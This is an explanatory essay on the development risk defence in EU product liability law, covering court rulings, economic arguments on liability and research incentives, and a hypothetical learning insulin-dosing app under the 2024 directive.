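# The development risk defence in EU product liability and its application to AI

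## What the defence says and how courts have applied it

The development risk defence in European Union product liability law frees a producer from paying for harm caused by a defective product if the producer proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence first appeared in Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive). Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 directive) keeps it but changes the wording on timing. The 2024 directive governs products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and covers software and AI systems.

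Courts have interpreted the defence in few judgments, and those concerned products much simpler than AI, such as bags of blood, a bottle of mineral water and a car airbag. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation that studied the defence for the European Commission, described its use in Europe as "still rather limited".

### Liability without fault

Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that the defendant was careless or broke a duty. This is difficult against a manufacturer, because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence. The 1985 directive added strict liability, which avoids this problem by making producers liable whether or not they were careless. The claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, as the European Court of Justice explained in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

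A product is defective when it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", given how the producer presents it, what uses are reasonably foreseeable and when it went into circulation. The producer's state of mind matters little. In an English case that the High Court of Justice recounts in *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), an elastic strap on a baby's sleeping bag sprang back and its buckle hit the baby's brother in the eye. The Court of Appeal found for the boy, and one judge said it was irrelevant whether the producer knew, or should have known, of the hazard before the accident.

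Article 7 of the 1985 directive lists several defences to strict liability, and the producer must prove any it relies on. One is the later-defect defence, for a defect that probably arose only after the product went into circulation. The development risk defence, in Article 7(e), requires the producer to prove that, when the product went into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". The defence arises only if the claimant has already proved a defect. If it succeeds, a person injured by an unsafe product receives no compensation under the directive.

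### A compromise

Talks on a directive began around 1970, after the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects. The Commission at first wanted the opposite of Article 7(e). Under Article 1 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive relating to the approximation of the laws* (1976), a producer was to be liable "whether or not he knew or could have known of the defect", and a second paragraph made clear that this included defects that the science of the day could not reveal. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission reasoned that such cases would be extremely rare. It added that excluding them would leave the injured consumer to bear the risk of unknown defects alone, whereas a producer could spread the cost over all its customers through the price. In return, the Commission proposed to end liability after ten years, since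 it thought an unlimited period unreasonable while science kept advancing.

Industry argued that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and would inhibit innovation, and the Community's Economic and Social Committee took up this concern in 1979. The final text included the defence, but Article 15(1)(b) allows member states to derogate from it and hold producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, as a few do. Arbour (2014), in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence*, writes that the defence was so controversial that the Council had no political choice but to leave the matter to each state.

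### Other meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers often call Article 7(e) the state-of-the-art defence. The name causes trouble, because the same phrase commonly describes two other things.

Compliance with industry practice can be a good answer to a charge of negligence, but it is not a defence under Article 7(e), even if the manufacturer followed the usual standards and tested as thoroughly as its competitors did. In the 1997 case, Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General (an officer who advises the European Court of Justice before it rules), said that it does not help a manufacturer that nobody in its class takes the necessary measures if existing knowledge would allow them. American usage adds to the confusion. According to a leading American restatement of product liability law, which Arbour quotes, "state of the art" has meant industry custom, the safest technology in commercial use,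 or the cutting edge of scientific knowledge. Only the last of these meanings is close to the European defence.

The other is the rule in Article 6(2) that a product is not defective merely because a better one follows. If a claimant points to a safer model and the producer shows that it came out five years later, the court disregards the later safety features when deciding what the public was entitled to expect. This rule helps determine whether the product was defective, which the claimant must prove. Article 7(e) applies after the claimant has proved a defect.

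### Fixing the date

A court applying the defence must first establish the relevant date, because knowledge that became available later cannot count against the producer. Under the 1985 directive, this is the date the producer put the particular product into circulation. The defence can therefore cover one item but not an identical one sold a year later.

The English blood litigation shows how much this can matter. The claimants were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products in England and Wales from 1 March 1988 onwards. They did not accuse anyone of negligence. Doctors already knew that transfusions sometimes passed on a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, but researchers identified the virus only in 1988. The American company Ortho disclosed details of a screening test in April 1989. Japan began screening late that year, and the British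 blood services followed on 1 September 1991.

The blood authority's counsel argued that the infection became discoverable when routine screening became reasonably practicable in the United Kingdom. The judge, Mr Justice Burton, thought this confused knowledge with precautions. On his reading, the defence depends on whether knowledge of the danger was accessible, and a producer that could have learned of the danger only shortly before supplying the product gets no extra time to react. If the question were instead when a producer could have started using a test, some delay would make sense, and for that alternative analysis he accepted a date of 1 March 1990 "with some misgiving".

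### Establishing the accessible state of knowledge

Once the date is settled, the court has to decide whose knowledge matters. The United Kingdom implemented the directive in its own words in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which let a producer escape liability if a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered" the defect. The Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence because a manufacturer could win by showing that it had taken its industry's standard precautions. The British government agreed that the test had to be objective but maintained that its Act meant the same as the directive.

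The European Court of Justice read Article 7(e) strictly. The relevant scientific and technical knowledge includes "the most advanced level" and is not restricted to the producer's own industry. It does not matter what the producer knew or could have known, because the law presumes that it was informed. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

The Commission still lost. The British Act placed the burden of proof on the producer, did not limit the level of knowledge to be considered, and required judges to interpret it in conformity with the directive. The Commission could not cite any British judgment that had interpreted it otherwise. The ruling is a slightly odd authority because it sets the test for the whole Union, yet the judges had no product, defect or victim before them and expressly left the difficulties over accessibility to national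 courts.

Tesauro's opinion gives some guidance on which research counts. He compared an American university researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with an academic in Manchuria who publishes the same finding in Chinese, in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because the Manchurian academic had spotted the defect. But if even one isolated opinion in the accessible literature holds that a product may be dangerous, the risk is no longer unforeseeable, even if most scientists disagree.

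That is a demanding standard. The Manchurian example is less convincing now that search engines and translation software make local journals easier to find and read. Burton already had doubts about it in 2001, remarking that Manchuria would be a poor example if the product were one for which it was famous. He suggested that a better modern example was unpublished research held in a company's own laboratory. The blood litigation did not require him to decide whether a producer could rely on the defence when the secret research was its own, and he left that question open. A court seems unlikely to excuse a producer that had access to the research in its own files, although the European Court's wording of the objective test does not address the point.

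### Asking whether that knowledge allowed discovery

The courts have disagreed most over what must have been undiscoverable. "The defect" in Article 7(e) could mean either the flaw in the particular item that hurt the claimant or the hazard in that kind of product. Usually a producer who can discover one can discover the other. But in the blood litigation, everyone in the field knew that some bags carried hepatitis, and for part of the period nobody had a direct test to tell which.

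The blood authority argued that "the defect" meant the flaw in the particular item, as it must in the neighbouring later-defect defence. The claimants answered that a known danger cannot be a development risk. The High Court of Justice thought the wording could support either reading, so it looked to the defence's purpose. Burton reasoned that the defence exists for unknown risks, and that the authority's reading would extend it to known ones. Once accessible information reveals a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot identify the defective items or, like a blood service, has no choice but to supply. A flaw that affects only occasional items can still qualify for the defence, but only until accessible information reveals the problem. The court ruled for the claimants, also finding that the public had never accepted the danger, since doctors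 knew of it and rarely told patients.

Two years earlier, the County Court of Amsterdam had reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *Scholten v Foundation Sanquin of Blood Supply* (1999), a patient received blood containing HIV. The donor was in the window period, when an infection is too recent for standard screening to detect. The blood foundation put the chance of this at one in a million. The court held that the blood was defective because the Dutch public was entitled to expect HIV-free blood and did not generally know of the remaining risk. However, it accepted the defence because, although a newer, more sensitive test existed, using it for screening was not yet possible in practice.

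Burton declined to follow this part of the judgment for two reasons. The Amsterdam court had said that the foundation could not have been "expected" to use the newer test, but expectation belongs to the question of defect, which the patient had already won. It was also unclear whether anyone had put the known-risk argument to the court. Both criticisms are fair. The danger of infection in the window period was known when the patient received the blood, so the foundation would have lost on Burton's approach. The Dutch decision, from a court of first instance, is best read as showing that the defence can succeed even for a known risk if a court asks whether the flaw could be found in each individual item.

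An Australian court applied the defence item by item in 2000, when it excused the sellers of oysters that carried hepatitis A even though this hazard of oysters was generally known. But the Australian statute refers to the defect in the goods at issue, which makes that reading much more natural there.

Germany's highest civil court had faced the problem first in BGH (1995), where a returnable bottle of mineral water exploded as a nine-year-old girl went to pick it up. The bottle had a hairline crack that the bottler could not detect, even with seven separate inspections using the latest technology. The court held that consumers expect a bottle to be free even of microscopic damage that could make it burst, and it refused the defence.

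There are two accounts of why the defence failed for the bottle. HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996), a bulletin of the German accident insurers' federation, reprints the headnote, under which the defence can cover only design defects. That rules out manufacturing defects, which are flaws in an item that departs from the producer's own plan. Burton read the judgment more closely and found another reason in it. People had long known that refillable bottles of fizzy drinks may explode, so the danger was not a development risk, even if the crack in a particular bottle was unavoidable. Both accounts give the same result for the bottle, but they differ when a production process goes wrong in a way no one had seen before. Excluding all manufacturing defects would make the producer liable, while Burton would let it plead the defence. His reading fits the text better, because Article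 7(e) does not distinguish between design and manufacture.

In 2009 the German court dealt with a car airbag that had a faulty triggering system. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2013), commenting on a later judgment, explains that under the German test the defence applies only if the general risk of failure that comes with the chosen design was unrecognisable. For an airbag, the question is whether anyone could have known that a system triggered in this way might fire by mistake. A manufacturer does not avoid liability by showing that it could not foresee the exact fault that set the airbag off.

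German and English courts thus read the defence in much the same narrow way. The more generally a court describes the danger, the more likely it is that somebody had already noticed it. For example, people knew that airbags can misfire long before anyone could have described a particular misfire. Neither line of cases explains how general the description may be, and a court that made it general enough could defeat the defence every time, because people have always known that new products can fail.

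### Placing the burden on the producer

The producer must prove all this, and a court left in doubt must find for the claimant. But the standard of proof is the ordinary civil one, more likely than not, and the blood litigation shows that it can be easier to meet than the word "undiscoverable" suggests.

Burton made a second set of findings in case a higher court preferred the authority's item-by-item reading. On that reading, the authority had to prove that the tests of the day would have missed the virus in a given bag. Before March 1990 there was no direct test that it should have been using, but there were two indirect ones, which blood banks in the United States had begun to introduce in 1986. One measured a liver enzyme. The other detected traces of a past hepatitis B infection, which meant the donor was more likely to carry the other virus too. Together they would have caught about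 40% of infected donations. They would therefore more likely than not have missed the virus in any given infected bag, and the authority would have proved its defence for those two years. The claimants' counsel objected that the authority ought to prove this for each bag individually, but Burton accepted the statistics.

From March 1990, direct screening combined with the indirect tests would have caught most infections (95% of those with the first genetic type of the virus, 70% with the second and 86% with the third), so the defence would have failed for everyone infected from then on. The choice between the two readings of "the defect" therefore decided the claims of people infected in the two years before that. On the authority's reading, a flaw still counted as undiscoverable even though available tests would have found it 40% of the time.

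### Already known, or findable?

In the blood and bottle cases, the general danger was known, and the parties argued about what followed from that. It is harder to say whether a defect is discoverable when nobody has yet noticed the danger but a test using existing methods would have revealed it.

Thalidomide illustrates the difference. Animal trials had failed to show that the drug was toxic. Arbour observes that if "discoverable" means already known, the defence appears to apply and the victims go without compensation. Alternatively, one could say that the manufacturer could have discovered the defect by following the animal trials with proper human trials.

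Some of Burton's language favours the first reading. He describes the defence as protection against the unknown, and he treats a risk as known once information about it is accessible. The wording of Article 7(e) favours the second reading. Knowledge that "enables" a discovery is most naturally knowledge with which someone could make it, and the phrase would be a roundabout way to describe a discovery already made. Burton also leaned towards this reading in his alternative findings. The blood authority argued that the indirect tests could not "discover" hepatitis C, because they did not detect it. He rejected this, holding that a precaution that would have removed the infected blood was enough, even if nobody could have named the virus.

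A risk may be suspected before it is known. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale around 1999, and a trial that became available in March 2000 raised a question about heart attacks. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after a further study found that the drug doubled the risk of cardiovascular events. Australian judges, applying a defence close to the European one, held that the first trial was not enough to establish scientific knowledge, so the manufacturer could rely on the defence. Under Tesauro's view that one isolated opinion makes a risk foreseeable, the defence would probably have failed.

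The findable reading fits the text better, but it is harder to apply. A court would have to decide which tests existing methods allowed, how many of them a producer must be taken to have run, and whether an expensive or unusual one counts. Arbour warns that such scrutiny brings fault back into the case and makes trials longer, which strict liability was meant to prevent. The known-only reading avoids that inquiry, but it treats a producer that never looked for a defect the same as one that looked hard and found nothing.

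## Deciding who should bear undiscoverable risks: the economic arguments

Economists judge a liability rule mainly by how it changes what producers do before anyone is hurt. This lets them address a question the courts have left open, which is how to treat a producer that never looked for a defect. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber examine how liability affects care, activity, research, innovation and insurance. They find no general answer, because making producers pay for undiscoverable defects does good in some of these respects and harm in others, and the balance depends on the product.

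### Care

The care level is how much a producer spends on making its product safe. It is optimal when spending one more euro on safety would reduce expected harm by one euro. A producer that has to pay for the harm will spend about the optimal amount of its own accord, provided it can estimate the harm.

Faure and colleagues report that Schäfer and Ott, in their German textbook, argue that this mechanism fails for undiscoverable defects. Nobody can guard against a hazard they don't know about, and extra care of the ordinary kind would not reveal it. If they are right, liability for such defects moves money from producers to victims without preventing any accidents.

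The argument holds for measures aimed at a particular hazard, but some precautions also reduce the harm from hazards that nobody can identify in advance. A producer can sell a new product in small numbers at first, keep records of who bought it and follow up complaints. These steps limit the damage whatever the defect turns out to be, and a producer without the defence has more reason to pay for them.

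Courts could also judge a producer's care by what people know at the time of the trial. Ben-Shahar studied this form of fault-based liability in 1998. According to *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015), he showed that producers may spend too much or too little on safety whether courts use knowledge from the time of the trial or from when the producer acted. The one exception is that using knowledge from when the producer acted gives the right incentive to invest in safety devices before marketing. Producers may overspend partly because a little extra care can free them from all liability. Strict liability without the defence avoids this because the court does not assess the producer's care.

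### Activity

A producer's activity level is how much of its product it sells. Under fault-based liability, a careful producer does not pay for accidents, however many units it sells, so the price leaves out the cost of the harm and people buy too much. Strict liability includes that cost in the price, except where the development risk defence excuses the producer from liability for undiscoverable defects.

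Schäfer and Ott doubt that producers could respond sensibly here either, since they cannot plan sales around a hazard they know nothing about. Producers might instead leave the market out of fear. But a pharmaceutical company may know how often new drugs turn out to be hazardous, even if it doesn't know what is wrong with its own. Goeschl and Pfrommer cite research claiming that more than half of the drugs approved in the United States later showed serious adverse effects that trials before marketing had missed. A company can use such a rate to make a rough estimate of the expected harm without identifying any hazard.

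Suppose a product has a hazard that no study could find before sale, and the expected harm is €10m. The producer would make a profit of €8m before paying any compensation, and other people would gain €5m, as when a vaccine protects those who never take it. The product's expected net benefit to society is therefore €3m. But a producer that must pay for the harm would expect to lose €2m, because it does not receive the €5m, and would withhold the product. The defence would spare it from paying compensation, so it would sell the product.

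Without the €5m benefit to others, the product costs society €2m more than it brings in, but a producer with the defence would still sell it. The case for the defence therefore depends on benefits that the producer cannot charge for. Faure and colleagues say that genetically modified organisms, certain medicines and carbon capture may have such benefits.

A government can pay for such benefits more directly. In an American example from Cooter and Ulen, manufacturers agreed to sell a swine flu vaccine only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any injury claims. The vaccine reached the market, and injured people could sue the government. The development risk defence also gets products onto the market, but it leaves victims to bear the cost of their injuries.

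If nobody can estimate the harm even roughly, these calculations no longer work. The producer has nothing to weigh its €8m against, and a legislature cannot tell whether it faces the product worth €3m, the one that loses €2m or something far worse. Liability then makes producers more cautious, but not necessarily in proportion to the danger. Whether this extra caution is welcome depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and what the public would lose by waiting. Faure and colleagues advise legislatures to be wary of imposing liability where delay would be harmful, as with new cancer drugs.

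### Research into risk

As the one exception to their argument, Schäfer and Ott allow that liability can make it worthwhile to investigate whether a seemingly harmless product is dangerous. This is the main economic argument against the defence. Finsinger and Simon, assessing the 1985 directive, observed that firms are the first to collect hints of a hazard and then to acquire evidence of it. A producer excused for ignorance therefore has some control over how long it remains ignorant.

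*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) models a producer that does not know whether its product is dangerous, but can find out at a fixed cost before deciding how much to spend on safety. In an example with invented figures, a product has a 10% chance of containing a hazard that would cause €100m of harm. A €20m redesign would cut the harm to €10m. A study would reveal whether the hazard exists, and the producer will sell the product in any case.

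Without the study, the producer's best choice is to leave the product alone, at an expected cost of €10m (10% of €100m). Redesigning it has an expected cost of €21m, which is €20m for the redesign plus a 10% chance of the remaining €10m of harm. With the study, the producer redesigns only if the hazard exists. There is a 10% chance of this, and the redesign and remaining harm would then cost €30m. The expected cost falls to €3m plus the price of the study, so the study is worth up to €7m.

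A producer without the defence bears all of these costs, so its cheapest option is also the cheapest for society. It pays for a €4m study but not a €9m one. A producer excused from liability for any risk not yet known pays nothing as long as it stays ignorant. If it commissions a study, it loses that protection and must bear the expected €3m as well as the price of the study. It would therefore refuse both studies, and even a free one.

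| Producer's expected cost | No study | €4m study | €9m study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | €10m | €7m | €12m |
| Excused for whatever is not yet known | €0 | €7m | €12m |

In *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, the Fondazione Rosselli's 2004 study for the Commission, Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues expected a similar effect across whole industries. Where a monopolist or a few cooperating firms produce most of the relevant knowledge, the defence gives them a reason to avoid adding to it and to keep known defects secret. They thought the defence would work better in competitive industries, or where outsiders do the research, because firms then have a clear standard to keep up with.

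Faure and colleagues conclude that the defence should succeed only if further research would have cost more than it was worth. In the example, the defence would fail for a producer that skipped the €4m study and succeed for one that skipped the €9m study.

The legal test depends on whether knowledge was accessible, regardless of cost. If "discoverable" means already known, a producer can skip the €4m study and escape liability because nobody else has done one, whereas the economic test would make it liable. The law can also be stricter than the economic test. The defence fails if an obscure but accessible journal described the hazard, even when finding the article would have cost the producer more than the information was worth.

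If "discoverable" means findable with existing methods, the law comes closer to the economists' result. A producer would then be liable if it skipped either study, but it would still pay for the €4m study and not the €9m one. So in Shavell's model, the defence is never needed to prevent wasteful research. In the €9m case, the defence changes only who bears the expected harm of €10m, and so perhaps whether the product is worth selling.

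The economic test would also be hard to apply in court, because a judge would have to estimate the cost and value of research that nobody did. By the time of the trial, the hazard has proved real, so a study that would have cut the loss from €100m to €30m looks worth €70m rather than the €7m it was worth when the hazard was still uncertain. A judge who reasons this way would almost never allow the defence.

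Alaimo and colleagues suggested a legal version of much the same idea. A producer would remain strictly liable for defects within the state of knowledge. It would avoid liability for other defects only by showing that it had done reasonable research and that marketing the product was not reckless. They admitted that courts would struggle with this approach and proposed reserving it for very large cases.

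### When testing before sale is not enough

In Shavell's model, the producer can learn of the hazard before selling anything, and pays for all the harm if it doesn't. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* (2026) analyses harm that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered it. A seller that is strictly liable for this harm and pays only compensatory damages has reasons to test both too much and too little. It may test too much in secret, because if it finds a problem, it can make the public less likely to detect the harm by dropping the product or trying to fix it. It may test too little because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. To correct this under strict liability, courts would have to award punitive damages tailored to what happened. Immunity from liability for the unknowable harm can remove the distortion without such complicated damages.

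This contradicts Shavell less than it seems to. His result concerns hazards that a study would reveal before sale, whereas the immunity that Lee considers covers harm that was unknowable at the time, whatever the seller did. Her model therefore does not justify immunity for a producer that skipped a useful study. A court following both models would have to distinguish undiscoverable harm from harm that nobody had looked for, usually with evidence that the producer holds.

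Goeschl and Pfrommer also start from hazards that are discovered only through use. In their model, people decide over two periods whether to use a new technology, and everyone learns whether it is dangerous if enough people use it in the first. Early users bear the cost of any liability while everybody benefits from what their use reveals, so under strict liability there may be too few of them. A well-designed fault-based rule does better where the stakes are large and the technology is worth using only for what its use reveals. Such a rule sets the required care so that only those with the most to gain take part, rather than excusing everyone. Strict liability is still better where some people should use the technology even without that benefit.

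### Innovation

Huber argued in 1985 that manufacturers liable for unknown risks will not market products that might have them. They may hold back a new product even when it is safer than the old one, because they would rather pay for familiar harms than face unfamiliar ones. The usual example is vaccines that may have unknown side effects. Landes and Posner, writing the same year, expected liability to push manufacturers to develop safer technology instead of waiting for information to emerge.

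Both effects are plausible, and which dominates probably depends on the size of the possible claims. Alaimo and colleagues report American work by Viscusi which found that product liability encouraged product innovation overall but discouraged it when liability was very high. They predicted that abolishing the defence would bring more small improvements and better manufacturing processes, but less product variety, basic research and radical innovation. Calderini and Cantamessa added in *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, slides for a workshop held as part of the project, that a firm can reassure nervous customers by accepting the risk of a radically new product.

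### Insurance

Producers also argue that they could not insure against undiscoverable defects. Insurers set premiums by estimating the likelihood and size of losses, and past claims are little help in doing this for an unknown hazard. Alaimo and colleagues thought there might be no insurance market for the industries where development risks matter most.

Faure and colleagues are less pessimistic. Insurers already cover some unknown hazards through general liability policies, often without realising it, and can charge extra for the uncertainty. Producers can also agree to share one another's losses after the event, as the nuclear industry does. They need to agree on each producer's share but not on the probability of a loss, although the arrangement works best among firms with similar risks. Faure and colleagues do see a serious threat to insurance if the liability rule changes after the insurer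 has set the premium. A law that denied the defence only for products sold after a set date would avoid that problem.

A harder objection is that an undiscovered design defect can injure many people at once. Franzoni (2015), in *Liability law and uncertainty spreading*, compares the costs of leaving an uncertain loss with one producer or with the victims. Strict liability does better when accidents are unrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the producer does. If the harms are correlated and the victims numerous, fault-based liability does better, because under strict liability a single producer would face all the claims together. Franzoni excludes scientifically unknowable risks from his model, but this reasoning seems to apply to them too. It is less persuasive when individual injuries are severe, because each victim still bears a ruinous loss even when the total is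 spread across many people.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to do research. Shavell's result holds for a producer that cares only about average costs and has no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, considered producers that dislike risk and can insure. In the example above, an uninformed producer could buy full cover for a fair premium of €10m. If it pays for the €4m study and the insurer then sets the premium according to the result, its total cost is €4m nine times out of ten and €34m otherwise. This averages €7m, but a cautious producer may prefer the certain €10m and skip the study. Denying the defence does not guarantee that useful research takes place, though insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after claims.

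### Evidence from producers, Finland and Luxembourg

The Rosselli researchers looked for statistics on these questions and found very few. They contacted 291 companies, associations, experts and government bodies, and 89 replied, including 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations. They also interviewed 75 people by telephone and held workshops in Milan and Brussels.

Fondazione Rosselli's *Study on the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* asked producers how they would most likely respond to losing the defence. According to Alaimo and colleagues, 36% would put more money into safety research, 32% would try to insure, 24% would stop or greatly reduce innovation and 8% would change nothing significant. Few producers replied, so the 24% represents about six respondents, who were predicting their own reaction to a law that most of them opposed. Even so, more producers chose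 safety research than chose cutting innovation.

Finland and Luxembourg do not allow the development risk defence for any product. When they excluded it, producers' associations warned of damage to research and imports. The Rosselli study found no sign of either. Finland ranked well above the European average on most measures in the 2002 European Innovation Scoreboard. Insurers asked firms about exports to North America but not about exports to Finland or Luxembourg, and 94% of producers said they took no special steps when exporting to these two countries. The study also found no evidence of disruption in the industries for which Germany, France or Spain had removed the defence.

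This counts against the more alarming predictions, but it is only weak evidence that the defence makes no difference. The law that applies is generally that of the country where the product is sold, so a Finnish exporter could still rely on the defence in most of Europe. Finland and Luxembourg are also small enough markets for foreign firms to accept the risk of liability there. Only two Finnish producers or associations replied to the survey, and none from Luxembourg. Finland's pharmaceutical industry also financed a separate insurance scheme for people injured by medicines, which may have kept some disputes out of court. The researchers found no information on any court case in either country where the defence would have mattered.

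The insurance figures are similarly hard to interpret. Premiums in Europe ranged from 0.02% of sales for low-risk goods such as textiles to 0.4–0.5% for high-risk ones such as pharmaceuticals, although a summary table in the same study gives the upper end as 0.2%. Cover for exports to the United States cost two to ten times as much as for exports elsewhere. The study attributed America's liability problems largely to its juries, unpredictable damages and rules on legal costs, so the difference is weak evidence about the defence.

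Alaimo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the costs of full strict liability would be "extremely high". This conclusion rests mostly on theory and on what producers told them. *The Economic and Legal Bases of the Development Risk Defence*, a later article in the *European Review of Private Law*, argues that the case for keeping the defence is open to criticism.

### Liability or safety regulation

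A legislature can also address unknown hazards through safety regulation, which applies before anyone is hurt. Faure and colleagues compare regulation with liability using four criteria from an earlier Shavell article: who has better information, whether producers could afford the damages, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A regulator can save effort by investigating a hazard once and telling every producer, if scientists already know of the hazard but some firms do not. When nobody knows of it yet, producers are more likely than the regulator to find it because they work with the product every day.

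Regulation works better than liability when a disaster could cost more than the producer owns. A firm with €30m in assets has little more reason to prevent €100m of harm than €30m, but a regulator can refuse it a licence until it has done the required tests. Regulation also helps when harm takes decades to appear, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. But inspections cost money every year, whereas courts cost money mainly when someone brings a claim.

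Industry may also lobby a regulator to limit its scrutiny. This is a danger especially with unknown hazards, because the public is unlikely to notice that research has not been done. Faure and colleagues therefore recommend combining regulation with liability. If the law keeps the defence, more of the pressure to investigate has to come from the regulator, which can only demand tests that somebody has already thought of.

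## Applying the defence to an AI system that keeps learning

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) is too new for any court to have applied it. An invented case shows how a court might do so.

In January 2027 a company starts selling an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. The app learns from each user's blood-sugar readings and adjusts its doses, and the company can send it updates. In November 2027 a journal publishes a paper showing that an app that learns this way can drift and, after some months, start to recommend too much insulin, especially if the user's routine changes. The company does nothing. In March 2028 a woman who bought the app in January 2027 follows its advice, her blood sugar falls dangerously low and she has a seizure.

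### Whether the directive covers the app

The 1985 directive covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software. Article 4(1) of the 2024 directive settles this by listing software as a product. According to recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, this applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, the new term for what the 1985 directive called the producer.

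The company might reply that its app only gives information, which recital 13 excludes. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, thinks this exclusion still protects a phone app that gives wrong advice about edible mushrooms, just as it protects an e-book containing bad medical advice. But the software used the insulin user's readings to calculate the advice that hurt her. Nobody wrote that advice, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The company's argument would be stronger for a chatbot that repeated a faulty dosing table from a website.

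Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes dosing code in an open repository is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the code into its own product is liable for defects in that code. Supplying software free of charge still counts as a commercial activity if the supplier receives personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

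As first published, Article 2(1) applied the new directive to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while Article 21 kept the 1985 directive for products placed on the market before that date. Neither directive covered a product placed on the market on 9 December. A corrigendum of 7 May 2026 closed the gap by changing the date in Article 2(1) to 8 December. The insulin app falls under the new rules. An app sold a few months earlier might come under them later, because recital 40 treats a product as newly made available when an update, or its own continuous learning, substantially modifies it.

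### Proving the defect

Article 7 keeps the 1985 test of defect, based on the safety a person is entitled to expect, and adds the safety that the law requires. Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The company therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that the overdoses resulted from what the app learned after sale.

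Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, would limit Article 7(2)(c) to generative AI, by which he means systems that keep learning from their surroundings. The label is confusing because many generative models stay fixed after release, and a small dosing model can learn without generating text or images. Article 7(2)(c) covers "any ability" to learn, so it applies to the app whether or not it is called generative AI.

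It is less clear how safe the learning has to be. Izquierdo Grau reports that Atienza Navarro would compare the product's risk with that of a person doing the same task, whereas Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro would look for a reasonable alternative design. If people make more dosing mistakes on their own, the app might pass the first test. It might still fail the second if a simple maximum dose would have prevented the overdose. Article 7 does not prescribe either test. But according to recital 30, life-sustaining medical devices give rise to particularly high safety expectations, and the public would probably not accept an avoidable overdose even if the app was right on average.

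As under the 1985 directive, the user must prove her case while the company holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose its relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This can include compiling new documents from its existing data. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets.

Article 10 also helps her, because a court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the app obviously malfunctioned. A dose ten times her usual one would probably be an obvious malfunction, but a slow drift would not. She could rely on Article 10(4) for the drift. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely. She would not have to explain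 how the model works, and the November paper would supply most of the evidence she needs. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

A presumed defect also makes the development risk defence harder for the company to use. The company must prove that nobody could have discovered "the defectiveness", which is hard to do while nobody knows what defect caused the overdose.

### The exemption that remains

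The company could argue that the app was safe in January 2027 and became dangerous only by learning. This is the later-defect defence. Article 11(2) excludes it where the defect is due to software or to a lack of updates needed for safety, and that cause is within the manufacturer's control.

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it is able to supply updates, directly or through someone else. A manufacturer that has stopped issuing updates therefore remains in control if it could still supply them. Merely making it technically possible to connect another firm's add-on does not give the manufacturer control over that add-on.

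Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, wanted the German implementing bill to make this last point clearer. In *Drucksache 775/25 (Beschluss)* it asked for wording under which a manufacturer loses the later-defect defence only if the cause of the defect is itself within the manufacturer's control. The wording would matter if the company could update its app but an add-on it had never approved caused the overdose. The Bundesrat's version matches the directive, because the control condition in Article 11(2) applies to the listed causes.

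Article 11(2) removes only the later-defect defence and leaves the development risk defence in place. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau (2024) concluded that, under the Commission's 2022 proposal, a manufacturer cannot plead development risk while the product is within its control. The wording does not support this conclusion. Article 11(1)(e), like the proposal, expressly refers to the period of the manufacturer's control, and that reference would be pointless if control ruled out the defence. In practice, the defence may still rarely succeed when the period of control is long, because researchers have more time to find the defect.

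### The date for judging knowledge

The 1985 directive referred only to the time when the product was put into circulation, but Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 directive refers to the time when the product reached the market or to "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control".

The company would read "or" as letting it choose which phrase applies. If nobody could have discovered the drift in January 2027, the company would then win regardless of what researchers published in November. The user would argue that the two phrases cover different products, so the court should look at the date of sale if the manufacturer's control ends there, and at the whole period of control if it continues after the sale.

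The user has the better argument. Recital 52, which explains the defence, mentions only the period of control. Recital 59 repeats the "or", but it concerns member states' power to depart from the defence and describes the defence only in passing. The company's reading also makes the new words useless. Scientific knowledge rarely disappears, so a defect that was undiscoverable throughout the period was also undiscoverable at the start, and a manufacturer with a choice would always choose the date of sale.

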